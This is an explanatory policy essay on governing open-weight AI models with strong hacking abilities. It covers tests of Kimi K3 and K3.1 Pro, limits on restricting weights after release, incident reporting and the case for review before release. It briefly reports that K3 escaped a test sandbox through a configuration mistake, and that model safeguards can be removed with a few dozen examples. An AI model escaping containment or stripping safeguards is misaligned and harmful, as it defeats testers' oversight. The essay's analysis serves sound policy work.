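Tests of closed models can give warning months before open-weight models reach a similar level. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. If the usual gap between closed and open models held, open-weight models would reach a similar level between August and November. In that time, software companies could find and fix flaws, and governments could decide whether to restrict the next open releases.

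Testers may also get a chance to examine the open-weight model itself before its weights come out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.) The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few tests, but they did not have to guess its abilities from those of closed models. Testers don't get this time if a developer publishes the weights on the first day.

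### Where the inference can fail

Tests of Kimi K3 show how much the gap can vary. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. A government that expected K3 to match the April models would have raised a false alarm.

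The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. If closed models refuse many hacking requests, a model trained on their answers may copy their general skill without learning to hack. Other dangerous abilities may spread faster or slower, and AISI warns against applying its estimate to anything but hacking.

A test also measures a model only as it is at the time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3's next version, released in October, as K3 with far more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The new version was much better at hacking than K3 had been about three months earlier. Anyone else with K3's weights, enough computing power and the right expertise could try something similar, so a reassuring test result in July did not show how dangerous those weights could become.

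Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. K3 completed the same attack in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

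*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

If K3 succeeds in about 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is about 90%. The provider of a hosted model might notice the repeated attempts and ban the user, but nobody monitors a private copy. The 10% figure is very rough, though, and the simulated network had no defenders. TechInformed points out that the result does not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.

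Tests can also overstate risk, because an ability to cause harm may never be used. Similarly, EPA's first hormone tests flagged some chemicals that the agency then judged to pose no risk. Tests of closed models also give no warning if an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability first.

### What a restriction can do after publication

A government can still stop a developer in its territory from publishing the next version. This would limit how far open-weight models improve, though other companies could continue to develop the version already released.

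A government can also order websites to remove a model's files. The main such site is Hugging Face, an American company that hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Removing a model there would deter people who want an easy download, but someone more determined could get it from a foreign site or a file-sharing network.

Rules for companies that host models or rent out servers would have more effect on the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much equipment, so most would have to use a hosted service or rent servers. Governments could require these companies to check their customers and watch for misuse. Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer, so people could use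 them without going through a company covered by the rules.

Commercial users are easier to influence than criminals. A company with customers, auditors and insurers would probably stop using a banned model, and a ban on government purchases gives suppliers a reason to avoid it. Developers' own rules are less effective. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 106 (21%) had an acceptable use policy. About 61% had standard permissive licences, which grant such broad rights that there is little legal room to limit use. Even an explicit ban may not work. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were put to military use in China, although Meta's licence forbade it.

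No restriction can update a private copy, restore safeguards that a user has removed or show who has the weights. The 2024 US asbestos ban likewise did not remove the asbestos already in buildings. China's proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints".

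### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a developer's choice and the limits of national action

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It also said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing it.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the training of the open-weight version but kept ordinary programming tasks.

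Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%.

The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it remained very capable, with a score of 81%. Its predecessor, K3, had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removals, further training would have raised the score by 57.5 points, so they reduced the gain by about a sixth. Users could also train the model on security material themselves, though this would probably take more work than removing a safeguard that makes a model refuse.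 Gomes notes that removing such a safeguard can take only minutes and a few dozen examples.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, maintain safeguards and cut off attackers. Publishing an equally capable model without those controls adds to the risk even if it does not advance the frontier.

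The principle could also leave only about three months of lead time, and Moonshot both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Still, a company that tests its model with and without dangerous training material gives regulators the kind of evidence that few chemical companies supplied voluntarily.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had published the weights on Hugging Face. The British and US governments could not have ordered a company in Beijing to withhold them. Feng's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models when K3 came out in July, and that the models' growing use abroad had worried Washington. Such a ban would bind American companies and hosting sites but not users in other countries, and it would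 do little to stop attackers who already ignore the law.

China has more control over Chinese releases. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad. MiniMax completed its registration that month, and it also covers some models the company had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

The procedure gives Chinese officials a chance to intervene before publication. Their draft rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. If the final rules keep those categories, officials will have to decide whether either one covers a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking.

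### Would a system like drug-safety reporting work?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) draws lessons for supervising AI models in use from drug-safety monitoring, aviation reports and checks on financial transactions. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control that use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. The ratings assume that a cooperative company operates the model. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a capable state that runs its own copy. Further training can remove controls built into the model, but controls on the hosting platform can survive.

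Reports would therefore be most useful for hosted services, including those that run open-weight models for customers. Private copies lack most of the conditions that make reporting work for medicines. Even with medicines, where doctors usually know which drug a patient took, the median under-reporting rate is 94%. If an open-weight model helped with 1,000 attacks, investigators identified the model in a tenth of them, and they reported 6% of those cases, the agency would receive six reports. It would also have no count of users to compare them with.

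A reporting system could still collect warnings from testers and security companies before anyone is hurt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), describes how K3 used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from a closed test environment, without causing direct harm. An AI system wrote the description, so a regulator would need to check it against the original report. Incident records like this can help testers fix their equipment and learn what a model might do elsewhere.

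What happens after a report is less encouraging. US regulators did not suspend any laboratory's registration in 2024, despite hundreds of accident reports. Drug regulators usually respond to a warning signal by changing the drug's label, but an open-weight model has no equivalent label that every user must read.

### Does irreversibility call for review before release?

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with the strictest conditions for the most capable models. It also argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can undo a release.

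A simple calculation shows why irreversibility matters. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm from publishing a dangerous model and *F* the cost of holding back a harmless one. If holding a dangerous model back prevents all the harm, a government should do so when:

*p × M > (1 − p) × F*

This is the same as *p > F / (F + M)*. A government that holds back a harmless model can change its mind a few months later, so *F* may be fairly small. If *M* is 99 times as large as *F*, holding back the model makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Disagreements about open weights are often about the values of *p*, *F* and *M*.

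EPA's record on chemicals supports a check before release, because its reviews led to action on about 11% of new chemicals while it restricted hardly any existing ones. The case of the gene therapy Elevidys does too, because restricting the therapy could not help patients who had already received it.

Other cases show how slow a review can be. The 2014 pause in pathogen research lasted 38 months while officials decided what should replace it, and the EPA took eleven years to order its first hormone tests. Even a one-year review of an AI model would take longer than open-weight models now need to catch up with closed ones, so the model might be obsolete when it comes out.

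Tests before release would also miss some dangers, as drug trials miss rare side effects. The assessment of K3 took about a week, but it could not show what others would build from the weights.

### Does restricting weights displace the risk?

Gomes argues that restrictions can push people towards unofficial channels and foreign providers, where regulators see less of what they do. Restrictions would most hurt countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries have public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Open weights let the other countries run and adapt a model locally without sending their data abroad.

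Restricting open weights would also leave some misuse of closed models possible. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20, using a customisation service that OpenAI sold. However, OpenAI could change or withdraw that service, and nobody can do the same for published weights.

Displacement changes the calculation for holding back a model. If similar foreign models would cause most of the same harm anyway, holding back a domestic one prevents only a share *s* of it, and the condition becomes:

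*p × s × M > (1 − p) × F*

If *M* is still 99 times *F* and *s* is 20%, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 5% instead of 1%. If *s* is close to zero, the restriction achieves almost nothing. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how many other developers are about to publish something similar, which a government can estimate from the same tests it uses to measure the runway.

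Gomes's evidence is mostly about evasion. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These figures don't show that restrictions fail, because a restriction that some people evade can still slow competitors and give more time. AsiaOne reports that American chip controls have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them.

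Older cases show displacement more clearly. Manufacturers replaced PFOA with GenX, which the EU later listed as hazardous too. RotaShield is the best precedent for the argument that a restriction can do more harm than good, because poorer countries lost a vaccine that would probably have saved many lives there. Similarly, banning a model that helps people find flaws in old software might hurt a country with few security specialists more than it would hurt the United States. The comparison is imperfect because RotaShield could harm only the children who received it, while an open-weight model can help an attacker harm people in countries that never used it.

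Gomes would rather govern the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This could preserve access while making large-scale misuse easier to detect. But replacing existing chips would take years, and small models can already run on ordinary computers.
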